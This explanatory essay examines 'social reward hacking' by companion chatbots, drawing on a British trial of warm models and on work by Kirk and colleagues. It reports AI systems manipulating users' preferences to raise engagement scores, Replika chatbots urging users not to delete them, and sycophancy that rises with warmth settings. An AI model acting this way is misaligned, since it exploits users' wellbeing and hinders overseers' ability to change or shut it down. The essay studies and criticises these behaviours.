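"Social reward hacking" is when an AI uses social cues to change people's preferences or perceptions in ways that raise its short-term score but harm their long-term wellbeing. The score might be based on the length of a conversation, the amount people disclose or the ratings they give. This can happen without the AI or the user intending it, and without the AI feeling anything, because the user's own sense of being in a relationship is enough to affect them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write a simple chatbot called ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

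Users' attachment to an AI can also make it harder to switch off. Some Replika chatbots urged users not to delete them, but attachment can have this effect even without such urging. Users have grieved when companies changed or closed companion chatbots, and a company that expects such grief may delay a change needed for safety.

The British trial supports part of the argument. Researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a warm model, and it made them want more AI companionship, so a month of use can change the preferences by which people would judge the next model. Developers also shouldn't rely on first impressions, because most of the warm versions' advantage in engagement had disappeared by the twentieth conversation. But the trial doesn't show that the new preferences are worse than the old ones.

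To decide whether such a change is good, we need a standard other than the user's current approval. Kirk and colleagues suggest three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with others. These needs can conflict with what a user wants now. A chatbot that writes Sam's apology for him saves him an awkward hour, but he may get worse at apologising. The chatbot could suggest that he try first, but insisting would put its judgment above his. Kirk and colleagues don't offer a formula for settling such conflicts, but they want researchers to study real relationships over time, and developers to help users notice changes they wouldn't endorse if they knew about them.

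### Why this isn't a codependent model

In all these trials, any dependence was on the users' side. The warm model in the British trial lost nothing when its participants left. In simulated conversations, strongly steered versions hardly changed when users asked them to be friendlier or more like a tool. A codependent agent can't refuse or judge for itself, whereas this model could attract people while hardly adjusting to their requests.

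A flattering chatbot resembles a codependent person in one way, in that it fails to give an independent judgment. Warmth and flattery can go together. In Kirk and colleagues' tests of their British model, the average score for sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. But a chatbot can flatter someone who uses it only once, and Sam could come to depend on a chatbot that was always frank with him, much as he might forget how to cook if Ruth always cooked for him.

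The two problems therefore need different remedies. Developers can reduce flattery by rewarding accuracy and testing whether the model will disagree with users. To find out whether users have become dependent, they would have to study the users themselves. The trials are reasonable evidence that chatbots can make people more attached and more inclined to seek support from AI, but dependence also means doing worse without the chatbot. Researchers could test this directly by taking the chatbot away from some regular users, chosen at random, and seeing whether they returned to their friends or had no one to turn to.
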